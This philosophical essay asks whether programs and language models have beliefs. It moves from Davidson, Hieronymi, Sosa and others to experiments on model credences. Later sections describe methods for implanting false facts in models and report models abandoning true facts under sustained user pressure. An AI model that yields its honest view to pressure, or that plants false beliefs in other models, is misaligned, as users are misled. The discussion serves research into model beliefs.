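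Davidson accepts that we often explain what animals do by crediting them with beliefs, and that we may have no better way. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might likewise have no better way to explain one's movements than to say it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thinks this observer is justified but wrong, since the missile moves as it does only because its designers had that desire and the relevant beliefs. This explanation is incomplete. The designers' beliefs explain why the missile follows heat, but not why it turned left a second ago, since the designers had no idea where this aeroplane would be. Davidson's better reason is that a missile lacks the rich variety of behaviour a thinking creature could show, but this wouldn't count against a machine with a much wider range of behaviour.

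### Animals and infants

The first premise is the most doubtful. When the man finds his pocket empty, he has to register a conflict between "There is a coin in my pocket" and "There is no coin in my pocket". Both are about the pocket, so the conflict could make him search his other pockets without his having any thought about believing. Even the Bayesian heating controller could do something similar. After two "cold" readings, it assigns a probability of only about 13% to the next reading being "not cold", and its designer could make it take an extra reading whenever it gets such an improbable result. Davidson can say that the controller is at most startled, but then he needs a reason to think that every believer must be capable of more.

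Infants also seem to react when things go against their expectations. In an experiment published by Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues in 1985, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards towards a solid box. They looked longer when it seemed to swing through the box than when it stopped. Davidson could call this being startled as well, and looking times alone don't show that he is wrong.

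Three-year-olds are a harder case for him. They talk, and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs, but most fail the standard test of whether a child understands false belief. In one version, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it. Asked where the boy will look for it, three-year-olds usually choose the place where it is now. If this test measures whether a child has the concept of belief, the first premise implies that most three-year-olds have no beliefs.

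Davidson may have meant something less demanding by "concept of belief". In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies separates several meanings the phrase could have and argues, partly from research on children and animals, that Davidson's argument is unsound on each of them. On one less demanding reading, a believer needs only some grasp of objective truth. This makes the first premise easier to accept but the claim about language harder to accept, because a dog that looks behind the sofa for a missing ball may already have a little of that grasp. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Roskies grants, in a passage quoted in *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, that a rich kind of rationality may require thinking of oneself as a believer, but finds no clear argument that having beliefs requires it.

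Bennett comes close to accepting Davidson's claim about language but rejects the first premise. He thinks that many animals have beliefs, but suspects that only language could show that a creature has thoughts about thoughts. In one experiment he considers, Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney recorded a vervet monkey's alarm calls and played them through hidden loudspeakers when there was no danger. After a few false alarms, the other monkeys stopped responding normally to that kind of call from that monkey. Bennett thinks they were only following a principle that almost all animals follow, "If it doesn't work, drop it", rather than deciding that the monkey was a liar.

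Bennett is also unpersuaded by David Premack's work with chimpanzees. The chimpanzees watched a video of a person struggling with a task, then picked out the picture in which he solved it. A chimpanzee could do this by predicting what the person would do, without thinking about what he wanted. Bennett would credit an animal with thoughts about thoughts only if it had so many expectations about someone's behaviour that nothing but a few beliefs about that person's mind could organise them.

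The vervets stopped treating one monkey's calls as evidence of danger, and if Bennett is right, they did so without any idea of lying or truth. Very young children can also respond to some evidence that undermines other evidence, and *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* concludes that they do so with the same abilities adults use when they reflect. If so, people could learn to handle unreliable evidence long before they can think about their own beliefs.

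### Answering the question itself

Other philosophers start from what adults do when they make up their minds. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran observes that someone who wants to know whether she believes it will rain normally finds out by thinking about the clouds, not herself, and settling whether it will rain. He contrasts this with learning about one's own belief as an observer would. Suppose a therapist convinces a man, by pointing to how he treats his brother, that he believes his brother cheated him. If the man considers whether his brother did and finds no reason to think so, he knows about this belief only as he might know about a stranger's. *Reflection and Agency in Reflective Knowledge* uses the same contrast to distinguish ways of being aware of what one believes.

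A program could do a version of either. If a user asks for its credence in rain, it can read out a stored number or work out the answer again from its data. The second is closer to what Moran has in mind, although he would say that a person who settles the question also commits herself to the answer.

Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, makes this commitment central. Someone who believes that the butler did it has answered yes to the question of whether he did, and so can be asked for reasons that bear on the butler's guilt. Someone who intends to run for office has answered a different question, whether to run. This explains why people can't believe things at will. A large prize for believing that the butler did it might convince someone that it would be good to believe it, but that doesn't settle whether he did it.

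Bennett imagined a community, Credam, whose members can simply decide to believe something and then forget that they did so. Hieronymi accepts the story but denies that they believe at will. In her view, they *make* themselves believe, and the belief is a product of that action, as soup is a product of making soup. Suppose a Credamite decides to believe that the butler is guilty, but his power fails. We could ask him why he wanted the belief, but it would make no sense to ask why he thinks the butler did it, because he doesn't think so yet.

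The heating controller also separates the two kinds of reason, since the cost of a burst pipe affects whether it heats the room but not its credence that the room is cold. It does so only because nothing in it connects that cost to the credence. A person, by contrast, can recognise that a belief would be useful and still not hold it.

Hieronymi would hesitate to call a state a belief if the person weren't open to questions and criticism about whether its content is true. It might instead be a nagging illusion or a persistent thought. The person doesn't need to have good answers. A woman may be convinced that her lover will leave his wife while admitting that she has no grounds for it, and Hieronymi thinks she does believe it, because the question "Why do you think so?" applies to her. Being open to criticism is less obviously a functional role. A functional role can include how a system reacts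 to criticism, but whether the criticism is fair seems to be a separate question.

On this picture, a person's beliefs are her present view of things, not a stored record of what she once thought. If someone asks for her reasons, she can give one that has only just occurred to her. In *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason* (2011), Boyle similarly opposes what he calls the Process Theory, on which people control their beliefs only when they deliberate and reach a judgement. In *Active Belief* (2011), he argues that people exercise this control in holding a belief, not in doing something to it.

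It sounds odd to say that a sleeping woman is doing something just by still believing that Paris is in France. But "act" can mean the exercise of a capacity as well as an event, and perhaps she is exercising her capacity to respond to reasons as long as that capacity keeps the belief in place. This reading makes Boyle's view more plausible but also brings it closer to Flores's requirement that believers have a capacity to respond to evidence.

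Keeling (2023), in *Accounting for doxastic agency*, asks what makes a belief something a person controls rather than something her thinking happens to cause. In one example, Sally visits a hypnotist to become convinced that open water is safe. The hypnotist mixes up the patient records, and she leaves believing that smoking is bad. Her visit led to this belief only by accident, so we wouldn't credit her with it. Keeling thinks that ordinary reasoning differs because people are aware of what they are doing. Similarly, flicking a switch counts as intentionally turning on a light partly because the person sees herself as turning on a light.

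On Keeling's account, a person exercises agency over a belief if

- she is disposed to perform mental actions, as part of reasoning, that form or sustain it, and
- she is aware of these actions as part of reasoning and of exercising agency over that belief.

She needs only enough awareness to be able to say something like "I'm making up my mind about the rain". Keeling gives the example of someone who thinks about what to put in her bread while reconsidering a politician's record. She switches between pumpkin seeds and the economy but never mistakes a premise about one for a premise about the other.

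This is a good description of deliberate thought, but Keeling offers it as an account of the control that makes people responsible for their beliefs. She allows that infants and penguins may have some lesser kind of control, although nobody would criticise their beliefs. So even if her account is correct, a system could lack the control she describes and still have beliefs.

### Doubts about agency and reflection

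Setiya (2013), in *Epistemic agency*, thinks that people believe things for reasons and that their beliefs change over time, but that they are not active in believing in any further sense. He denies that responding to reasons is something people do, beyond being in certain states for certain reasons.

A deflationary view like this still has to distinguish believing for a reason from merely being caused to believe. Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, illustrates the difference with an urn of 100 balls. Tia draws 99, sees that they are all black, and becomes confident that the last one is black. Ham draws the same 99, but then a hammer blow to the head happens to make him confident of the same thing. Kearl says that Tia's confidence comes in the right way from a conditional belief that the last ball is black if the first 99 were. This conditional belief is itself sensitive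 to evidence, and Kearl compares it to a plan for thinking.

Kearl uses the example to defend the idea that people have control over their beliefs, but a Bayesian program resembles Tia much more than Ham. It stores a probability for each claim given each possible observation, and uses those probabilities to reach new credences. The simple heating controller may fall short because its stored probabilities never change. A program that adjusted its stored probabilities as evidence came in would have most of what Tia has.

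Hilary Kornblith is more dismissive of agency. In a remark that Kearl quotes, he calls it "nothing more than a bit of mythology". He mainly criticises the importance that philosophers give to reflection. A review in *Mind*, *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith* (2015), describes reflection as a process in which someone keeps believing that it will rain only if she believes she has good reasons to. Kornblith objects that her belief about her reasons also comes from a causal process, which can go wrong just as the process behind her belief about rain can. In a passage quoted in a review of *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, he says that people who ask themselves why they believe something often confabulate without knowing it.

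An experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson supports him. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, and more chose the pair on the far right than any other. They said they had chosen for quality, and almost none thought that position had made any difference. They might not have recognised their mistake even with further reflection.

Kornblith is right that checking isn't a different kind of thing from what it checks, but a check can still be useful if it tends to go wrong on different occasions from the process it checks. People who add up a column of figures from the top and then from the bottom are using the same skill twice, and they do catch mistakes. Stephens and Tjøstheim (2020), in *The Cognitive Philosophy of Reflection*, also argue for a broader notion of reflection than beliefs about beliefs, one that includes slow, deliberate thinking and the memory of particular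 episodes. A woman who wonders whether she left the fridge open, and remembers closing it, is reflecting in this broader sense, even though she is thinking about the fridge and not about her beliefs.

### Sosa on functional belief and judgement

Ernest Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015) takes a middle position by distinguishing functional belief from judgement. A *functional* belief is a state that guides what someone does, often without her noticing. A driver who slows down for a familiar bend believes in this sense that the bend is coming. A *judgement* is an act in which someone affirms something in an attempt to get it right through her own competence and not by luck. A quiz-show contestant who guesses is trying to give the right answer, but she isn't trying to get it right through competence, so Sosa doesn't count her guess as a judgement.

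Sosa illustrates the difference with an eye test. As the letters get smaller, a man reaches a row where he feels he is only guessing, but he still names every letter correctly for a few more rows. He is still reading the letters reliably but does not know it. Sosa says the man has "animal" knowledge of the letters but lacks "reflective" knowledge, which would require a competent assessment of his own performance.

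This lets Sosa agree with much of what both Bennett and Davidson say. Dogs and infants can have functional beliefs without reflecting on anything, while judgement requires understanding the difference between getting something right and getting it wrong. Ziff similarly distinguishes "committed" beliefs, which people form through conscious reasoning. On Ziff's account, people choose to bring evidence to mind but don't choose the conclusion.

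But the distinction doesn't settle what separates a functional belief from routine updating. A heating controller can't judge, but neither can a dog, so the controller's inability to judge is no reason to deny that it has functional beliefs. Kornblith's *Epistemic Agency* also questions whether Sosa needs agency at all, arguing that other parts of Sosa's theory can already explain why we evaluate beliefs as good or bad. Competence seems a likely candidate, since we can say that the man's eyes performed well in the test without supposing that he was trying to do anything with them.

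### A forecaster and a program

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. Two weather services each predict rain before 80% of the wet days and 20% of the dry ones. Today both predict rain for tomorrow. Each prediction multiplies the odds of rain by 4, so if the services are independent, the odds rise from 3:7 to 48:7. A Bayesian program and a human forecaster both do this calculation and reach a credence of 0.87.

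The forecaster can do several other things with the same data:

- question whether the data are sound,
- notice that she made a mistaken assumption,
- suspend judgement, and
- look for more evidence.

The forecaster might question the data because one prediction has yesterday's date on it, so the service may have sent out an old file by mistake. In functional terms, she has a state that reduces the effect of an input when something seems wrong with it. The controller that allows for a jammed sensor has a simple state of this kind, limited to a single fault. The forecaster relies on what she knows about dates, offices and computers rather than on a list of possible faults, and a program would need similarly wide knowledge to do as well. This is a large difference in breadth and integration, but it is still a difference in functional role.

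Next, she reads the small print and discovers that the second service buys its predictions from the first. The second prediction therefore adds no evidence, and her credence falls to 0.63. A program could also discover this if it started with a small credence, say 0.05, that one service copies the other. Independent services with these records would agree on 68% of days, whereas a copy would always agree. If the program tracks only whether they agree, its credence in copying rises to 0.71 after they agree for ten days in a row, and to 0.99 after twenty. When both then predict rain, its credence in rain will be about 0.63.

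The forecaster also recognises that 0.87 was a mistake, which is different from its going out of date when new clouds appear. A program that just replaces 0.87 with 0.63 doesn't record this difference, and Davidson would probably say that it can't. But the difference affects what the forecaster should do next. If she was wrong about the services, she should go back over last week's forecasts, correct the ones that relied on the same assumption, and warn anyone still using them. If the weather has changed, she needn't do any of this. A program could record which conclusions depend on which assumptions and withdraw those conclusions when an assumption fails. "Truth maintenance" systems have done this since the 1970s. Such a system has at least the functional side of recognising an error, whether or not it has the concept of belief.

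Suspending judgement is harder to describe, because the program always has a number. A credence of 0.5 doesn't amount to suspension, because someone can have a settled view that a coin's chance of landing heads is one half. If the forecaster learned that the services had invented their accuracy records, she might decline to give any figure. A designer could represent this with a range of credences and have the program publish nothing when the range is too wide. Jane Friedman has argued that suspending judgement also involves having the question open, as someone inquiring into it does. That too sounds like a functional role, played by a state that directs a search and ends when the search finds an answer.

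Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, thinks a person's total evidence can support believing and suspending judgement equally well. If so, the forecaster could sometimes do either without being irrational. A program would need something to break the tie, perhaps a random number. Unless we know what breaks the tie in people, it's hard to say the program is missing anything.

Looking for more evidence is the easiest of the four to put in functional terms. Suppose the town is planning an outdoor concert. Hiring a marquee costs 30 units and rain without one would cost 100, so hiring one makes sense if the credence in rain is above 0.3. The forecaster could call a colleague who knows for certain whether it will rain. The call would save the 30 units if the answer is no, so it is worth (1 − p) × 30, where p is her credence in rain. That is about 4 units when p is 0.87 and about 11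 when it is 0.63. If the time lost on the call is worth 8 units, she should call only after she has noticed her mistake. A program can do this calculation, which is essentially the one Ramsey's traveller makes at the crossroads.

Each of these abilities can be stated as a further functional role, at least in outline. Wanting has a functional role too, so anyone who objects that the forecaster wants to get the weather right, while the program only does things that tend to make its forecasts accurate, would need to say what else wanting involves. Hieronymi's condition is harder to restate. If the forecaster doesn't make the call because she never read the small print, and the town pays for a marquee on a dry day, people can fairly blame her for the oversight. They might replace the program or blame its designer, but it seems strange to blame the program itself, even if it could have logged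 the reason for its mistake.

### Monitors of monitors

If the weather program isn't a believer because it only applies rules to its input, then adding a second process to monitor it doesn't seem to turn its routine updating into belief, because the monitor also applies rules, in this case to the program's output. A third process to monitor the monitor would raise the same problem. Psychologists call such self-monitoring metacognition, and researchers have begun to measure it in language models.

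A similar regress threatens the claim that people take their evidence to support their conclusions. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 story, a tortoise accepts a premise, and also accepts that if the premise is true then so is the conclusion, but won't accept the conclusion. He asks for a further premise, that if both of these are true then the conclusion is true, and then for another. Nobody who had to add a premise at every step would ever conclude anything. At some point a person has to move from premises to conclusion without first forming another belief about whether the move is all right. When Tia concludes that the last ball is black, her conditional belief guides her, and she can't need a further belief that she should follow it.

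Shea notes that requiring an explicit belief about each inference seems too intellectually demanding and threatens a regress. Kornblith instead distinguishes inference from other causal transitions by its flexibility, without any second level. Shea proposes something in between, a "feeling of reliability" that attaches to the transition and helps to regulate it. A person can have this feeling without concepts of belief or truth, and because it isn't a further premise, it doesn't require a further inference. If its job is only to strengthen or weaken a transition, however, a number in a program could do the same. Someone who wants to exclude the program would then have to rely on what the feeling is like to experience.

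The regress also depends on picturing the monitors as a hierarchy in which each one checks the one below. People can instead check each of their methods against the others. The forecaster can use her memory to check a document and a document to check her memory. She can't question all her methods at once, but she can question each in turn while relying on the others, which doesn't require an endless series of checks. A program with ten assumptions could similarly test each one against the other nine. If all ten shared the same fault, the program would probably never detect it, and the same is true of people.

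Hieronymi and Boyle can avoid the regress more directly, because they don't think that treating evidence as evidence is a second process. When the forecaster reads the small print, she is thinking about the weather services and tomorrow's rain, not inspecting a belief. She is already answering the question of whether it will rain when she lets what she reads count for or against it. But if believing for reasons doesn't require a separate monitor, a program's lack of one doesn't show that its updating is merely routine.

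## What experiments on language models show

Researchers have begun to test language models for some of the features that philosophers treat as conditions of belief. A language model takes in a text, the *prompt*, and outputs a probability for each *token* (a word or part of one) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token in the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, and changes these lists in a series of steps called *layers*.

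Some critics say that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans evolved to track what is true, at least sometimes. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text.

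The usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on language models. An experimenter can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. But researchers can read all of a model's hidden states, change one of them and see what difference it makes. They can also restart the model from the same point, with no trace of their earlier questions.

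### Responding to evidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested whether seven models update their credences consistently. They showed a model part of a patient's record, such as her blood glucose, and took the probability it gave to "diabetic" as its prior credence. Then they revealed the rest of the record and took the probability again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes, and if she didn't. The prior and these two likelihoods determine what the new credence should be under conditionalization.

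Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to a patient having diabetes, and estimates that the new measurements are three times as likely in a patient with diabetes as in one without. The odds should go from 2:3 to 2:1, which is a credence of 0.67. If the model outputs 0.9 instead, the gap is 0.23, and its square is about 0.05. The squared gap averaged 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent of the seven models, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A squared gap of 0.25 is equivalent to a model outputting 0.9 when its own estimates imply 0.4.

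Pal and colleagues calculated a credence from each model's estimates of how likely the measurements were. For every model except GPT-4o, this credence predicted the real diagnosis better than the one the model gave, which suggests that a large gap doesn't just reflect bad estimates. Even the prior credence did better than the one the model gave. So for most of the models, seeing more of the record made the answers worse, although their other answers contained the information needed to improve them. However, the models had to reply with a single character, which left no room for reasoning, and much stronger models were available by late 2026.

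Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked in language models' hidden states for the effects of evidence. They were testing for HOT-3, one of the indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues drew from neuroscientific theories in 2023. A system meets HOT-3 if a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions guides its behavior, and if it is strongly disposed to update its beliefs in line with its monitoring of its own processes. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that meeting HOT-3 would not prove that a model is conscious.

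In a typical trial, a user writes that the capital of France is New York, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, and then asks what the capital of France is. The model reasons for a while before giving a final answer. To measure the "belief dominance" of Paris during this reasoning, the experimenters

1. take the hidden state at one position in the reasoning and one layer,
2. insert it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x",
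3. let the model continue the text, repeat this with the state inserted at several different layers, and score 1 if "Paris" appears in any of the continuations and 0 if it doesn't, and
4. average the scores over all positions and layers.

In symbols, the dominance of b during a piece of reasoning g is

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) × Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

where |g| is the number of positions, L is the number of layers, hᵢₗ is the hidden state at position i and layer l, and ψ is the score from step 3. Suppose there are 20 positions and 15 layers, so 300 hidden states. If "Paris" comes out of 165 of them and "New York" out of 30, their dominance scores are 0.55 and 0.10. The difference, 0.45, is positive when the true answer dominates and negative when the false one does.

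The experimenters used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested a false answer. These are the median differences for two of the models:

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
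| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Just mentioning New York has a fairly small effect, which doesn't fully explain the larger shifts. Both models give less weight to Reddit than to the encyclopedia. For Llama, though, citing the encyclopedia has almost the same effect as citing no source, so the difference comes mostly from giving Reddit less weight. For Gemma, the false answer usually dominates even when its only support is an anonymous post.

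This suggests that the states respond to evidence, but a fixed rule that gives more weight to anything near the words "Encyclopedia Britannica" would have the same effect. A harder test, similar to the case of the artificial frost on the window, would be to add that somebody had forged the encyclopedia entry and see whether the citation still made a difference.

### What belief dominance measures

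The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret as responses to evidence. Changing the instruction moves Gemma's score by 0.48, while changing the source moves it by only 0.18. An instruction to treat the user as authoritative might affect what the model should answer, but it is not evidence that New York is the capital of France.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues can accept this because they define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in the hidden states in response to an input. This representation guides the model when it responds, but is "not necessarily what the model holds to be true." They chose this definition because researchers have trouble separating what a model holds true from what is in fact true.

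One difficulty with the definition is that a person can't believe a concept such as "Paris", because it isn't a claim that can be true or false, like "Paris is the capital of France". A model explaining why New York couldn't be the capital would also have hidden states from which "New York" could emerge. Averaging over the whole reasoning reduces the influence of passing mentions, but the score still doesn't measure what the model takes to be true.

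The definition seems to cover acceptance as well as belief. A lawyer's premise that her client is innocent, for instance, guides what she does in court. A model that answers "New York" because of an instruction may be in a similar position. In another experiment, the model had to work out what "it" refers to in sentences like "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen". Some prompts instructed the model to contradict the logical reading. If a representation of the flower then guides the answer, that is little evidence that the model believes the flower wanted pollen.

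The measure seems to identify a wider class of states that guide a response, some of which may be beliefs. A lawyer's behavior outside court shows whether she believes what she argues in court. Researchers likewise have to look at more than one answer to find out whether a model believes what it says.

### Acting on a credence

The same experiments give better evidence that these states affect what models do. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a hidden state that encoded the answer the model hadn't chosen, and repeatedly added a scaled copy of it to the model's hidden states during the reasoning. The balance of probability between the two answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were promoting. Any shift in that direction counted as a success, even if the model's final answer stayed the same, so the chance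 rate was 50%. The intervention sometimes reversed the final answer. Adding noise or an unrelated representation had no similar effect.

A state can influence an action even if the action isn't sensible given that state. Pal and colleagues examined this by getting each model's credence on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then giving it the market's odds and some money to bet. Suppose a model's credence in an event is 0.7, while the market implies 0.4. The model should bet all its money on the event if its goal is to maximise its expected winnings, but only half if its goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, which penalises large losses more.

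The models did poorly. Even when the experimenters ignored the size of the bets, no model picked the side its own credence favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models were often wrong more than half the time. Even if a forecaster treated the market's odds as evidence and moved part of the way from 0.7 towards 0.4, her credence would still be above 0.4, so she should still bet on the event, only less. Most of the models could also bet correctly on a fair coin, and they tended to choose the same side under both goals. Their bets seem to have depended on something fairly stable other than the credence they gave.

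*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar gap in games, where a model earns less than it would by making the best use of the estimate that researchers can extract from its hidden states. The estimate is still present in the layers where the model settles on an action, so the model doesn't seem to use it fully. This makes the dual-role definition harder to apply to language models, because the state that best tracks the evidence may not be the one that has the most control over the action.

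Smolin and Wilder found much more consistency in newer models, which had to reason before answering. As well as asking about kidney disease, they asked models who the werewolf was in transcripts of a party game, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. The 16 responses to each case were three judgments of probability and 13 decisions. If z is the single hidden number behind them, the formula for a yes-or-no decision is

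logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where aⱼ = 1 means answering yes to question j, and the logit of a number is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(z/(1 − z)). The constants αⱼ and βⱼ depend on the question but not on the case, and βⱼ has to be positive, so a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely.

Suppose a model is deciding whether to recommend screening a patient, and α is 2.2 and β is 2. If z is 0.25, the model is as likely to recommend screening as not. If z is 0.5, it recommends screening about 90% of the time, and if z is 0.1, about 10% of the time. A larger β would make the change more abrupt. The strongest models came close to having a threshold, like the heating controller that turns on the furnace when its credence passes 0.25. In weaker models, the relation between credence and decision was weak and noisy.

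Smolin and Wilder predicted the decisions from the probability judgments, and the judgments from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses, and adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. The formula also worked on kinds of decision it hadn't been fitted to. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% as much predictive power as using all the other responses.

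The weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. A rule to screen anyone with at least a 33% chance of disease is equivalent to a rule that treats missing a case as twice as bad as screening a healthy person. Both set the same threshold as a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if she isn't. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept the bet than to follow the equivalent rule. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder plot these thresholds, showed very little of this sensitivity.

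This is the best evidence so far that some language models act on something like credences. It concerns single decisions on fixed information, so it doesn't show how the credences would respond to new evidence. It also doesn't show that the credences are accurate. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can act just as its stated probabilities require even if the things it rates as 80% likely happen only half the time. The heating controller would also pass the test easily, since its single credence predicts both when it heats the room and when it drains the pipes. The test can therefore tell coherent systems from incoherent ones, but it can't tell whether a coherent system has beliefs or just well-organised routine updating.

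### How far a new fact spreads

A belief should also combine with whatever else the believer thinks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B false facts and seeing how far the effects spread. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the correct temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods of implanting a fact:

- stating it in the most convincing prompt they could find,
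- *mechanistic editing*, which changes weights associated with that particular fact, and
- *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model further on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and the like that take the fact for granted.

They then gave the model tasks where the fact mattered but the question didn't mention it. For example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out. Facts from prompts and from documents affected all of these, though the most absurd facts had less influence. Mechanistic editing often changed one consequence of a fact and left others unchanged.

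This is much more like a belief than Stich's unconscious rule of grammar, which affects only a narrow range of a linguist's thoughts. But in one case the integration was incomplete: a model that had learned from documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. People can also have conflicting beliefs in different parts of their thinking, as David Lewis did about the streets of Princeton. But Lewis corrected his beliefs when he noticed the conflict, and Slocum and colleagues found that models rarely reversed a position mid-reasoning.

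The experimenters also examined hidden states using *probes*, small separate programs that learn to tell from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. Ordinary probes classified most facts from prompts and documents as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to find anything that distinguished implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. These detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones from documents, such as invented news from after the model's original training. Detecting an implanted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the generated documents contain more expressions of surprise than ordinary text does, and a probe may be detecting that difference.

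Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same results without training a new model for each fact. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact between special markers before each document. They wanted the model to learn to treat anything between those markers as something it already knew. They counted an answer as a success only if it followed the fact and never mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

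The new states were weaker than those produced by training on a single fact. The model was more likely to give them up when a user asked whether it was sure and said that authoritative sources disagreed. Sutradhar and Roger also used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a hidden state into the words it would tend to produce. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but they were mostly absent in the trained model.

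Sutradhar and Roger raised the success rate further by rewarding the model for following the fact without mentioning its source. As they acknowledge, this makes the success rate harder to trust, because a model can learn not to mention the prompt without coming to believe the fact it contains. The lens is some help, since the rewards didn't depend on it. Even so, the model would treat nearly any fact between the markers as known, whether or not there was a reason to accept it, much as Anna would have believed the opposite about her tap water if the hypnotist had said so.

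### Standing firm and giving way

Slocum and colleagues treat surviving a challenge as a sign of belief. They either told a model that it had just learned something false and should go by common sense, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Facts given in prompts usually did not survive, but most facts learned from documents did. Yet Helton and Flores hold that belief requires the ability to change in response to evidence, and some of the second model's arguments contained good evidence. A state that survived every argument, however good, would be like Sheryl's conviction about the farmers' market.

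The two views are compatible if a belief should survive pressure but yield to evidence. A test of this would vary the quality of the argument while keeping its force and length the same. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested one side of it by applying pressure without evidence. They chose five facts: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, astronauts landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. In each conversation, a user denied one of these facts and then tried 20 tactics in turn. The user appealed to friendship, for example, or argued that the model's convictions are only statistics, but never gave specific evidence against the fact.

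All eight models from October 2025 gave way on all five facts, typically within three to eight turns. The eight models from February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, held out longer. Appeals to friendship had less effect on some of them, but all eventually yielded to general sceptical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence was only statistical, then gave up the particular fact on that basis.

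Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way. They didn't test people, some of whom might also hesitate about 2 + 2 after 20 rounds with a determined sceptic. The conversations also can't show whether a model changed its view or just went along with the user. In one exchange, a user asks DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable and take a risk, and the model replies that it is putting down its shield and that the Earth is flat. This reads more like role-play than a change of mind. The experimenters told models not to agree hypothetically and left out replies that did so openly, but a model could still pretend to agree without saying so.

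The newer models tended to keep their position while they could answer the objections and to give it up when they couldn't. Giving way to an argument one can't answer is also, in a sense, responding to reasons. Sokol and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that these facts don't work as *core* beliefs, which people protect even when they lose the argument. That is a reasonable conclusion about these models, but a belief needn't be a core belief, and most human beliefs aren't.

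### Reporting on hidden states

The second half of HOT-3 concerns metacognition. A model's comments on its own confidence are weak evidence of metacognition, since the model may be imitating how people talk. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' predictions of whether they will succeed at a task are better than chance but overconfident. In another design, a model answers a question, rates the probability that its answer is correct, and then either commits to the answer or abstains. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes from this kind of test that the ratings track whether the model will commit to its answer more closely than whether the answer is correct.

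Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models can report something in their hidden states. They showed a model 30 questions, each labelled low, medium or high according to its dominance score. They then asked the model to label new questions, without explaining what the labels meant. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma was right 42% of the time for the false answer's dominance and 48% for the true answer's. Llama was right 54% and 46% of the time, respectively.

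A model could predict these labels without any access to its own states, for example by using the fact that questions citing an encyclopedia tend to get a certain label. Two further tests make that explanation less likely. When the dominance scores of Gemma and Llama differed, each model predicted its own scores better than the other's. When the experimenters inserted a hidden state that encoded the false answer, without changing the text, the share of "high" labels Gemma gave that answer rose from 17% to 47%, so its reports depended partly on its hidden states.

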